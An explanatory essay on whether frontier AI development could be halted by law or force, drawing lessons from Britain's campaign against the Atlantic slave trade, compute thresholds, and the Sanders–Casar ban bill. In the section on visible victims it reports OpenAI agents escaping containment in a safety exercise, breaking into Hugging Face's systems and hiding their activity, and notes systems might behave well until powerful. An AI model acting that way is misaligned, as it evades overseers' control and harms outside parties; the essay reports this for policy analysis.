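# Can frontier AI development be halted by law or force? The evidence from the abolition of the slave trade and other bans

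## What a halt would mean, and the slave trade ban in outline

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop that work, either for a fixed period or until somebody can show that it is safe to continue. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think nobody yet knows how to control. A halt is any enforced stop to the training of frontier models, whether temporary or lasting until stated conditions are met. A common reply is that no government could keep a halt in force. Earlier bans provide some of the little evidence on this question, and Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is among the longest and best documented.

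### How companies make a frontier model

A company that wants to build a frontier model first needs AI chips, specialised processors that do AI calculations far faster than an ordinary computer can. People often measure computing capacity in equivalents of one such chip, Nvidia's H100. An H100 cost around $30,000 in mid-2025 and draws about as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The largest data centres, the buildings that house and cool these chips, hold hundreds of thousands of them. One such site uses as much electricity as a small city.

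The next step is training. Engineers write a fairly small program that works through a huge body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, hundreds of billions of numbers or more, until the model performs well. This takes months for the strongest models. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, so even its developers have trouble predicting what it will be able to do. They usually refine the model further, in a phase called post-training, before running it for users. Running the model is called inference, and it needs much less hardware than training.

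The size of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a simple product:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

An H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 100,000 of them running for 100 days would do about 3.5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP). A single chip would take about 27,000 years to do the same work.

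Most of the case for controlling compute follows from this. To prevent a very large training run, a government has to keep large numbers of expensive chips from working together for months, but it does not have to understand the model. The supply chain for those chips is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential machine. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call compute the main point of intervention on the current path of AI development. The legal form is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law requires approval or forbids training.

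But compute is only a proxy for what people are worried about. Algorithmic progress, or better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model this year may miss some in a few years. A limit on training also does nothing about dangerous models that already exist, so a government has to control how people run them. For this reason, Barnett and colleagues treat the powers to restrict training, inference and post-training as separate capacities.

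### Pausing, pacing and prohibiting

People use the word "pause" for several different policies. One is a voluntary pause by companies, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for in an open letter in March 2023. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It added that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, a passage that Sen. Bernie Sanders's office (2026) quotes in a draft bill.

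Pacing means that training continues, but more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for work on risk prevention to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, proposed among other measures a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training for its own next model by at least six weeks. That delay was voluntary, but the waiting period would be required by law, so pacing can happen with or without coercion.

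A temporary legal moratorium binds every developer in a country until some event ends it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would stop advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently.

A prohibition until conditions are met has no end date. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training above a set scale until developers can build superintelligence safely, which the drafters think could take decades.

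Only the moratorium and the prohibition are halts in the strict sense, since nobody enforces a voluntary pause and pacing doesn't stop development. The line between those two is not firm, because a moratorium can become an indefinite ban. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from the effective altruism community, distinguishes past technology moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, from those that later became indefinite bans. The pause in the American bill could be short or indefinite. It would end once the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president who disliked AI could leave posts empty for years, while one who liked it could fill them and publish lenient rules within months.

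### What force means

In this debate, force means coercion by states, ranging from fines, prison sentences and the seizure of equipment to sanctions and, in the extreme, military action against countries that defy a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and one of the best-known advocates of a halt, openly defends such force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argues that lawful force, at its best, is predictable and avoidable, because people can learn the rule and obey it. For the same reason, he wants the states behind a ban to make their threats plain in advance, so that no government enters a conflict because it misread them.

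Private violence is a separate question. On 10 April 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a suspect with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The campaign group PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). The suspect had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, but PauseAI says he never had a role in the organisation. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "utterly indefensible" in the *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI US, a separate American group, requires its volunteers to sign a commitment to nonviolence and to obeying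 the law, according to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

Policies like these do not bind every individual. *You can't trust violence*, an essay by an advocate of reducing AI risk, mentions an earlier threat involving a former member of Stop AI, a protest group with an explicit policy of nonviolence.

The campaigners object to violence on practical as well as moral grounds. Yudkowsky points out that if someone ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy its unused chips and carry on. A ban works only if it holds everywhere, and no private person can bring that about. *You can't trust violence* adds that attacks would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and make international cooperation harder.

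### Three questions inside "is it feasible?"

People arguing about whether a halt is feasible often run three questions together. The technical question is whether determined states could detect and stop forbidden training. The adoption question is whether enough states would ever agree to try, and the duration question is whether a ban would last once states had adopted and enforced it. The answers can differ. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the MIRI treaty, believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist and warn that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

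Barnett and colleagues, who overlap with the treaty's drafters, graded the tools that a halt might need by how ready they are. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres got the top grade, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way. Mechanisms inside the chips that would report their location or limit their use got the lowest, meaning that not even a functional prototype exists. These are, by their own description, preliminary estimates, and they come from people who want governments to be able to halt AI. Most of the plans they examined rely on some tools with the lowest grade. The treaty avoids this at first by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. That probably makes the scheme more enforceable, but it also makes it harder to persuade a government that regards its data centres as secret to join.

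Amodei's position shows how easy it is to confuse these questions. In his second essay, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. The last two concern whether a halt is desirable. The first bears on feasibility, since a ban could have holdouts, the states that refuse to join, and members that cheat, but it does not show that inspectors could not find a large training run.

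His view on slowing down seems to depend on what other countries do. He said in 2026 that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" if they also slowed, according to the text of a bill on GovInfo, the US government's publications site. A government that will stop only if its rivals do needs verification, a way to check that the other parties to an agreement are complying. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

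The If Anyone Builds It site argues that a halt gets harder with every month of delay, because more chips spread and better algorithms reduce the number that a dangerous project needs. The chip count would stop growing if a ban ended production. Algorithms are harder to stop because they exist in researchers' heads and notebooks, so a halt might begin well and weaken each year even if nobody openly broke it. Past bans provide very little evidence about whether an inspector could recognise a training run, but better evidence about how states come to adopt a ban and what happens to it over the following decades.

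### The British campaign, 1787 to the 1860s

People who reject the idea that advanced AI is inevitable often point to technologies that states or scientists chose to hold back. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* uses such examples while acknowledging that the analogies are imperfect. The slave trade was a business rather than a technology, and people cite it for other reasons. Britain, the leading slave-trading nation of the late eighteenth century, outlawed its own profitable trade and then spent some sixty years pressing, paying and sometimes forcing other countries to follow. From the start, its government faced the objection that if Britain alone stopped, its rivals would take over its share. American advocates of an AI halt face the same objection now.

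The main dates are these.

- 1787: Abolitionists in London formed a committee to campaign against the slave trade.
- 1807: Parliament passed the Act for the Abolition of the Slave Trade, which barred British subjects from the trade from 1 May, with a few months' grace for ships already at sea.
- 1808: The Royal Navy began to patrol the West African coast for slave ships.
- 1815: The powers at the Congress of Vienna condemned the trade as repugnant to humanity but set no date for ending it.
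- 1817: Portugal and Spain granted Britain a right of search, permission for one state's navy to stop and inspect another state's merchant ships in peacetime.
- 1833: Parliament passed an Act to abolish slavery itself in most British colonies, with effect from August 1834.
- 1835: Spain accepted an equipment clause, a treaty term that let a court condemn a ship for carrying slaving equipment, such as shackles, even with no captives aboard.
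- 1850: British warships seized slave ships in Brazilian waters, and Brazil passed a law against the trade that it went on to enforce.
- 1862: The United States granted Britain a right of search, the last important slave-trading nation to do so.
- About 1867: The trade to Cuba, the last large market, came to an end.

The 1807 Act cut off the supply of new captives but freed nobody whom British planters already held. Accounts of the case often confuse it with the 1833 Act. The committee had deliberately chosen to target the trade rather than slavery itself in its first months, and Thomas Clarkson, one of its founders, later gave two reasons. The first was that planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat the people they held less brutally. The second was that Parliament had an undisputed right to regulate commerce, while many doubted its right to interfere with property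 inside the colonies. By the 1820s many abolitionists thought this narrow approach had failed, and in 1823 they began a new campaign against slavery itself.

They had reason to think so. By one set of estimates, ships carried about 683,000 captives across the Atlantic between 1801 and 1810, the decade in which the Act passed, and about 694,000 between 1821 and 1830. The number did not fall below 200,000 a decade until the 1850s.

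## Winning a majority against a profitable industry

Parliament could outlaw only Britain's part in the slave trade, and even that took abolitionists twenty years. Most people who wanted to end the trade could not vote, and the business was near its peak. According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. West Indian sugar alone was worth about 4 per cent of Britain's national income.

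### The campaign, 1787 to 1807

Many Britons disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about the origins of the abolition movement, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown stresses the wide gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. He compares the attitude of the time to the way people now regard eating meat, which they know is cruel but continue to do.

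The London committee of 1787 set out to turn that unease into votes. Nine of its twelve founders were Quakers. Quakers and other Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) supplied nearly all of the movement's money and organisation, but for many years they avoided leading it in public because their reputation for backing every kind of reform alarmed conservatives. The public leaders were instead Anglicans such as Clarkson, who had no known sympathy for democratic demands, and William Wilberforce, an MP close to the prime minister, William Pitt.

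Brown says the abolitionist campaign worked by "making visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". Clarkson gathered much of the evidence. He toured the slaving ports, questioned sailors and ships' surgeons, and bought shackles and other equipment to show to people who had never seen a slave ship. Abolitionists also circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold.

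In 1788 local committees sent Parliament 102 petitions against the slave trade, with probably more than 60,000 signatures. In 1791–92 they sent 519, with about 390,000 signatures, equal to just under a fifth of Britain's adult men. Nobody in Britain had petitioned on this scale before, and contemporaries noticed that more people had signed than had elected the sitting Parliament.

After the Commons rejected an abolition motion in 1791, campaigners also urged people to give up West Indian sugar. Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 did so. The boycott probably did the planters little harm, because a slave revolt in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony, had just made sugar scarce. But it gave women, and others without a vote, a way to take part in the campaign.

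In April 1792 Wilberforce moved to end the slave trade. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, proposed adding the word "gradually", and the Commons passed the amended motion by 230 votes to 85. MPs later chose 1796 as the closing date. The House of Lords then insisted on hearing evidence for itself and never passed the measure.

War with revolutionary France began in February 1793, and conservatives came to see every reform as a step towards revolution. British republicans all supported abolition, and the French republic had abolished slavery, which made the cause look French. Pitt's government suppressed most reform groups and banned meetings of more than fifty people, although it didn't suppress the religious bodies that abolitionism depended on. Abolition bills failed in 1795, 1796, 1798, 1799, 1804 and 1805.

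By 1806 the comparison with France helped the abolitionists instead of hurting them. Napoleon had restored slavery in 1802, so Britain could claim moral superiority over its enemy by abolishing the trade. The naval victory at Trafalgar had also made the empire safer. Pitt, who had voted for abolition but never made it government policy, died in January 1806. A coalition took office under Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who both wanted to end the trade.

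In May 1806 Parliament forbade British traders to supply slaves to foreign colonies and to the territories that Britain had captured from France. Ministers presented this as a war measure, arguing that Britain should not strengthen captured islands that it would probably have to return at the peace. Kaufmann and Pape call this a pretence that fooled nobody. When an opponent in the Lords accused Grenville of disguising abolition as national interest, he answered that if so he would be glad, "not of the disguise, but of the abolition". An election in November strengthened the government, and in February 1807 the Commons backed full abolition by 283 votes to 16. A few weeks after the Act passed, a dispute over Catholic rights brought the government down.

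### Why Parliament gave way

The oldest modern explanation for abolition is economic. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that sugar slavery was already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. If he was right, abolition is a poor guide to AI, because Parliament was only closing a failing business.

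The figures for 1807 contradict him. Britain's shares of both the slave trade and world sugar output were still rising, and its West Indian trade peaked at 21 per cent of all overseas trade in 1803–07. Another historian, Seymour Drescher, set out this evidence in *Econocide* (1977), whose title refers to abolition as economic suicide. In the thirty-five years after the 1807 Act, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape, who draw on Drescher, call the decline thesis discredited. The thesis fits the 1833 Act somewhat better, since by then the price of sugar had been falling for years and West Indian planters were in real trouble. But the 1807 Act had caused some of that trouble by cutting off their supply of labour while their rivals went on buying enslaved people.

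Britons also had some idea of what they were giving up. In 1789 a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the trade, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Even Liverpool, the centre of British slaving, replaced a well-known defender of the trade with an abolitionist MP in 1806. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the whole effort, including lost trade and dearer sugar, cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Most of that total is estimated lost business, so it can't be very precise, but nothing suggests that Britain gained overall.

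Brown's explanation starts with the American War of Independence. Before it, he says, there was a kind of conspiracy of silence about slavery, because it benefited everyone in the empire except the enslaved. When the empire split, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, so moral complaints about slavery became politically useful to both sides. Brown claims only that the war created the conditions for an abolitionist movement, not that it caused one. He also thinks almost every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them. Clarkson, in his early twenties, wanted to make his name. Quakers had first withdrawn from slaveholding to reinforce their own religious identity.

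Kaufmann and Pape attribute abolition mainly to religion and party politics. In their account, Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Anglican hierarchy as a single corrupt system that also oppressed them at home, and they believed that God punished nations for their sins. Many Britons saw the loss of the American colonies as such a punishment, which helps explain why the movement arose in the 1780s. People who believed this were willing to accept very large material losses.

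When Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, nearly all MPs outside two small groups were open to persuasion. Wilberforce could count on around thirty committed MPs, whom their opponents nicknamed the Saints, and the West India interest had a core of between twenty and thirty-six. The three largest Dissenting groups were about 3.5 per cent of the adult population and had little political power. Writers often summarise the argument as one about religious reformers who held the balance of power in Parliament, but that fits only the years after 1832, when a wider franchise made Dissenters about 21 per cent of the electorate and close elections made their votes decisive.

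Kaufmann and Pape argue that both parties backed abolition because it was the easiest reform available. Conservatives needed to show that an unrepresentative Parliament could still respond to the public. Widening the vote would have threatened their own power, and the king opposed Catholic emancipation, but the burden of abolition fell mostly overseas. For the Whigs, the more reform-minded party, abolition was the most they could get. The Saints had nothing to bargain with, since they would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so both parties supported them only for the credit. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", a logroll being an exchange of political support. Their account explains well why abolition became law decades before parliamentary reform. It is less helpful in explaining why this happened in 1807 rather than in 1792 or 1804, for which the war and Pitt's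 death probably matter more.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who drew on Brown's research, argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could plausibly have gone the other way and left slavery in place in a modern economy. Brown is more guarded. He agrees that abolition was not inevitable, and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century without British power behind the campaign against it. But he declines to call the outcome unlikely or highly contingent. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one.

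The parliamentary record suggests that chance affected when abolition passed more than whether it would pass eventually. The Grenville government lasted little more than a year, and a delay of a few months could have put the bill before less friendly ministers. But all sides had believed since 1792 that a measure this popular could not be put off for long. It took another fifteen years, during which the harm continued, but they were right that public demand would last, and it survived a war and a decade of repression.

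### Paying the slave owners

The 1807 Act gave slave traders no compensation. The 1833 Act went further by taking away what the law had treated as the planters' property, and Parliament set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Based on Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt, the payment equalled about 5.6 per cent of a year's national output. Contemporaries expected it to require a 4 per cent increase in all taxes for ten years.

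Most abolitionists opposed compensating slave owners because they denied that anyone could own a person. Working-class radicals objected to their taxes going to rich planters. Parliament approved the compensation anyway because most MPs, Whigs included, came from the upper classes and did not want to set a precedent for taking property without payment. By then the planters' group in the Commons had shrunk to between twelve and nineteen MPs, too few to stop the Act. The money therefore did more to reassure the many more property owners who might have sided with the planters than to buy off the planters themselves.

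The Act also gave the planters several more years of forced labour, called apprenticeship. When planters treated apprentices no better than before, campaigners told the public that it had paid £20 million and slavery had continued anyway. Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838, two years early, although the leaders of both parties opposed this.

The US government could conceivably compensate AI companies in a similar way. The same share of today's American output, which is roughly $30 trillion a year, would be about $1.7 trillion. The companies' losses might be smaller than that, because they would still have their data centres and a ban on training would not necessarily stop them selling models they had already released. The losses would also be harder to value, since investors have paid for growth that has not happened yet. Campaigners would probably hate the idea, as most abolitionists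 did. The official summary from Sanders and Casar lists punishments for companies but does not mention compensation.

### The American campaign in 2026

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 is the closest thing the movement has to a mass petition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hardin (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; evangelical leaders; and a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

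Such a broad coalition agreed partly because the text leaves a lot open. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, while other signatories presumably thought they were asking for a ban.

The institute released a national poll at the same time. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 73 per cent supported robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this does not follow, because someone who wants more rules, or who has no opinion, may still want American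 companies to build superintelligence first.

The 64 per cent figure is more relevant to a halt, though it comes from a campaign group's own poll. As reported, the proposition includes a safety condition that is hard to reject and leaves out the cost. Respondents could agree to it in a few seconds, whereas the petitioners of 1792, though a smaller share of the population, put their names to a demand on Parliament, and some of them expected to lose money if it succeeded. Polls like this one are good evidence that a politician can support a halt without looking strange, but weak evidence that voters would punish one who didn't.

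The main proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The leaders of each chamber sent the bills to committee, where they remain. According to The Standard, the House bill's pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, about one thirty-fifth of the 100-day training run calculated in the previous section. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or release ones that were not yet public. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

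Some support comes from inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes current employees who endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, speaking for himself, said that the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The abolitionists also relied on insiders, including former slave-ship surgeons. MPs in the 1790s could judge the surgeons' testimony more easily than legislators can judge these employees' warnings, because the surgeons described what they had seen on voyages, while most of what the employees fear has not happened.

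Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight of AI, which puts them at odds with Trump. The West India interest, by contrast, did not ask Parliament to regulate it. These calls do not amount to support for a halt, and Amodei has rejected one outright. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office noted that the major companies had said they would pause if their technology became too hard to control, and complained that none had taken "meaningful steps" to back this up. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model is a small step of that kind.

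Voluntary restraint of this sort could help either side. If a leading company stops for a while and survives, it is harder to argue that nobody can risk a pause. But legislators may also conclude that a law is unnecessary. In 1823 the British government answered a proposal for emancipation with rules for milder treatment of slaves and vague promises of eventual freedom. Abolitionists saw this as a delaying tactic, and the planters ignored most of the rules.

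The president and the AI industry stand against the bill. The industry is investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the bill's sponsors in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026). Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before Sanders introduced the bill, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) reports. He seems to have meant something vaguer than the usual sense of the word, since he announced in the same speech that government documents would say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". His policy is clear enough from his executive orders. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licensing before companies release new models, and in June he signed an order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models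 with the government first, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026).

After the sponsors introduced the bill, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. Even if every Democrat agreed, which is far from certain, Trump could veto the bill, and an override needs two-thirds of both chambers. In Britain before 1832, no reform had a chance in Parliament without the support of the party that controlled the government, and abolition of the slave trade passed within fourteen months of a change of prime minister. Halting AI development by statute in the United States probably requires a different president or a change of mind by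 Trump.

Local politics has been more active. Around 45 measures on data centres were on American ballots in the midterms, and voters passed about 33 that restrict the centres, according to figures Landes repeats from other reporting. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, and Landes warns against treating these results as votes against AI research. The warning is fair, but the abolitionists succeeded even though few of their supporters cared about slavery alone.

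A town can refuse a data centre, but the company can then build it in the next county. A national construction ban would turn local complaints into pressure on the whole industry. Sanders proposed one in a bill that the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to committee in March, which would stop new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Sanders and Bannon are already on the same side in this fight (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). An American version of the saintly logroll, if one exists, is more likely to start with concern about electricity bills than with concern about superintelligence.

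### Visible victims and forecast harm

The most obvious objection to comparing the two campaigns is that abolitionists could point to millions of people who had already suffered on the ships, and could use a diagram to show how. AI campaigners fear a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and experts disagree about how likely it is. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, a philosophy paper on how to bring about a lasting ban, Sterri and Skjelbred think people are unlikely to support one unless they can see the harm.

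Accidents might make the danger visible. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. Axios reports that they were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill. Yet nobody died, and the episode fits a difficulty that Sterri and Skjelbred describe. People with money at stake can present a small accident as a glitch that engineers will fix, while an accident too large to explain away may come too late for a ban to help. There may also be no warning if dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to.

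Like AI campaigners, abolitionists relied on a forecast. Kaufmann and Pape judge that abolitionists worried most about the fate of their own country, which they expected God to punish. In 1807 James Stephen, a leading abolitionist, told Britons to look to Africa and the West Indies for the causes of the calamities threatening them. Millions of people took an invisible danger seriously because it fit what they already believed and what their ministers told them every Sunday. AI campaigners have no institution comparable to the churches behind them. Some scientists support them, but others say the opposite.

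Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough to make a country accept heavy losses, and that Britain acted because abolition was part of a programme to reform Britain. They were not writing about AI, but their conclusion is encouraging for people who want to halt it, because a campaign that asks voters to protect their own jobs, their children and possibly their lives doesn't need that much altruism. Sanders's attacks on "AI oligarchs" also resemble the Dissenters' attacks on planters and bishops, because they tie a distant danger to a domestic elite that many people already resent.

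A halt would also impose costs on the public at home. British consumers lost little that they would notice when the slave trade was abolished in 1807, but from 1835 to 1846 a tariff that protected free-grown sugar from slave-grown competition cost them at least £5 million a year. Voters tolerated this until a campaign for cheaper sugar defeated the abolitionists and Parliament equalised the duties. It was the only time in those decades that mass opposition beat them. Americans who use AI at work, or whose pensions depend on technology shares, would feel a halt sooner than Britons felt abolition. If a halt stopped only the training of new models and left existing ones in use, people who had already lost jobs to AI might feel that it had come too late or did not address their problem.

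### Gradual and absolute demands

Movements of this kind argue over whether to accept partial reforms. Small reforms help people now, but they can take away the anger that a larger change needs. Sterri and Skjelbred find this dispute in socialism, civil rights and animal welfare. Their discussion of AI starts from a paper by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who argue that ordinary safety work may raise the risk of extinction because it prevents the minor accidents that would alert the public to the danger. The three would use accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban.

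Sterri and Skjelbred have doubts about the ethics of letting accidents happen and would rely on unemployment instead. Mass job losses are harder to dismiss as a glitch than accidents are, and they would bring in trade unions, which, unlike a small group of safety experts, can organise across borders. The losses would have to come fast, because if AI replaces workers slowly, governments can calm them with concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for not retraining. The paper therefore suggests that campaigners might, in the short run, support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

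The paper admits that this plan is "ethically dubious", but defends it on the grounds that society normally accepts automation as a permissible way to harm people, since nearly everyone gains in the long run. It also says that sudden unemployment might bring to power authoritarians, who would be worse at international cooperation, and would add to the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Unions would not trust allies who had worked to put their members out of a job, so one group of campaigners would have to speed up automation while another organised its victims. The plan would fail if the public found out, which seems a serious weakness since it has been published.

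The timing may also be a problem, because AI could become dangerous before it has replaced many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers must keep selling products to attract investment, so automation should come first. Their reply is plausible if investors want to see revenue before they pay for the next model, but weaker if they are willing to fund a long race on the promise of an eventual payoff.

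The British abolitionists made their largest gains by making existing harm visible, which gives little support to the idea that campaigners must let things get worse. They also repeatedly accepted partial measures, with mixed results. They compromised from the start by attacking the trade and leaving slavery alone. This won the 1807 Act, but slavery continued for another generation. The 1806 Act was narrower still, but it took effect at once, required the abolitionists to give up no larger demand, and showed the following year's Parliament that a majority existed.

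The "gradual" amendment of 1792 let MPs vote for abolition while postponing the date when anyone had to stop trading. By that date the country was at war and the majority had gone. Historians still disagree about whether Dundas meant to save abolition or to block it. The Commons had rejected immediate abolition a year earlier and the Lords were hostile, so a stronger motion might also have failed. Still, a partial ban that begins immediately looks safer than a full ban that begins later. By that standard, a binding limit on the largest training runs, or a short moratorium already in force, would serve supporters of a halt better than a promise to prohibit superintelligence once some future agency is ready. The Sanders–Casar bill has the order right, since its pause would come before the new department's rules. It is unknown whether a weaker version could attract Republican votes, but in September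 a bipartisan group of ten House members asked their leaders to speed up existing AI oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports, and members can support those bills without believing in superintelligence.

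## Defining what the law forbids

Once abolitionists had their majority, the law had to define what traders were forbidden to do and how a court could establish that they had done it. Britain kept rewriting those rules for almost thirty years after 1807. Supporters of an AI halt have a similar drafting problem, but theirs is harder because nobody has yet seen the thing they most want to forbid.

### From fines to shackles

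The 1807 Act treated slave trading as illegal commerce. Anyone who broke it forfeited the ship and owed £100 for each captive. These penalties were large, but a trader could treat them as a business risk and hope that the profits from his successful voyages would cover his losses. Henry Brougham, a lawyer and MP, argued that fines would not deter men who expected such profits. In 1811 Parliament passed his bill to make slave trading a felony, punishable by up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. An Act of 1824 classed slave trading at sea as piracy, which carried the death penalty until 1837.

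The harshest sentences probably had less effect than one would expect, because someone still had to catch the trader and convince a jury. The United States also made the trade piracy, in 1820, but hanged only one man for it, in 1862.

These penalties applied to British subjects. For foreign ships, Britain depended on treaties, and the early ones had a loophole. Under the 1817 agreements with Spain and Portugal, a naval officer could bring a suspected slaver before a court with judges from both countries, but the court could condemn the ship only if captives were aboard. A slaver could therefore lie off the African coast with shackles and provisions in its hold, wait for the patrol to leave, and load its captives in a few hours. The rule also gave a crew about to be caught a reason to get rid of its captives. In 1831 the crew of the Spanish ship *Rapido*, with the navy chasing them up the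 Bonny River, threw more than a hundred people overboard in shackles.

From 1822 Britain negotiated treaty amendments that let courts condemn a ship if it had carried captives earlier in the same voyage. Equipment clauses went further, because they required no captives at all. The Netherlands accepted one in 1823, France in 1833 and Spain in 1835. The Spanish treaty listed the suspect equipment: open gratings where a merchant ship would have solid hatches, spare planks for laying a second deck, shackles, a cooking boiler too big for the crew, and more water casks or rice than the crew needed. Any one of these was enough to condemn the ship unless the owner could explain it. A merchant with a hold full of casks, for example, could show a customs certificate that they were for palm oil.

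The clause therefore made preparing for slave trading an offence and required the owner to justify the preparations. Traders adapted, partly by sending the equipment ahead in other ships, but they could no longer wait openly.

### Banning superintelligence itself

Campaigners mostly want to prevent superintelligence, so the obvious law is one against building it, but such a law is hard to word. The official summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Common Dreams quotes a narrower definition, under which the AI must exceed human performance "across most domains". Under the first wording, a prosecutor could argue that the ban covers chatbots already on sale, because they match people across a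 broad range of tasks. That argument is harder to make under the second. The bill carries up to 20 years in prison, and American courts strike down criminal laws that leave ordinary people guessing about what is illegal.

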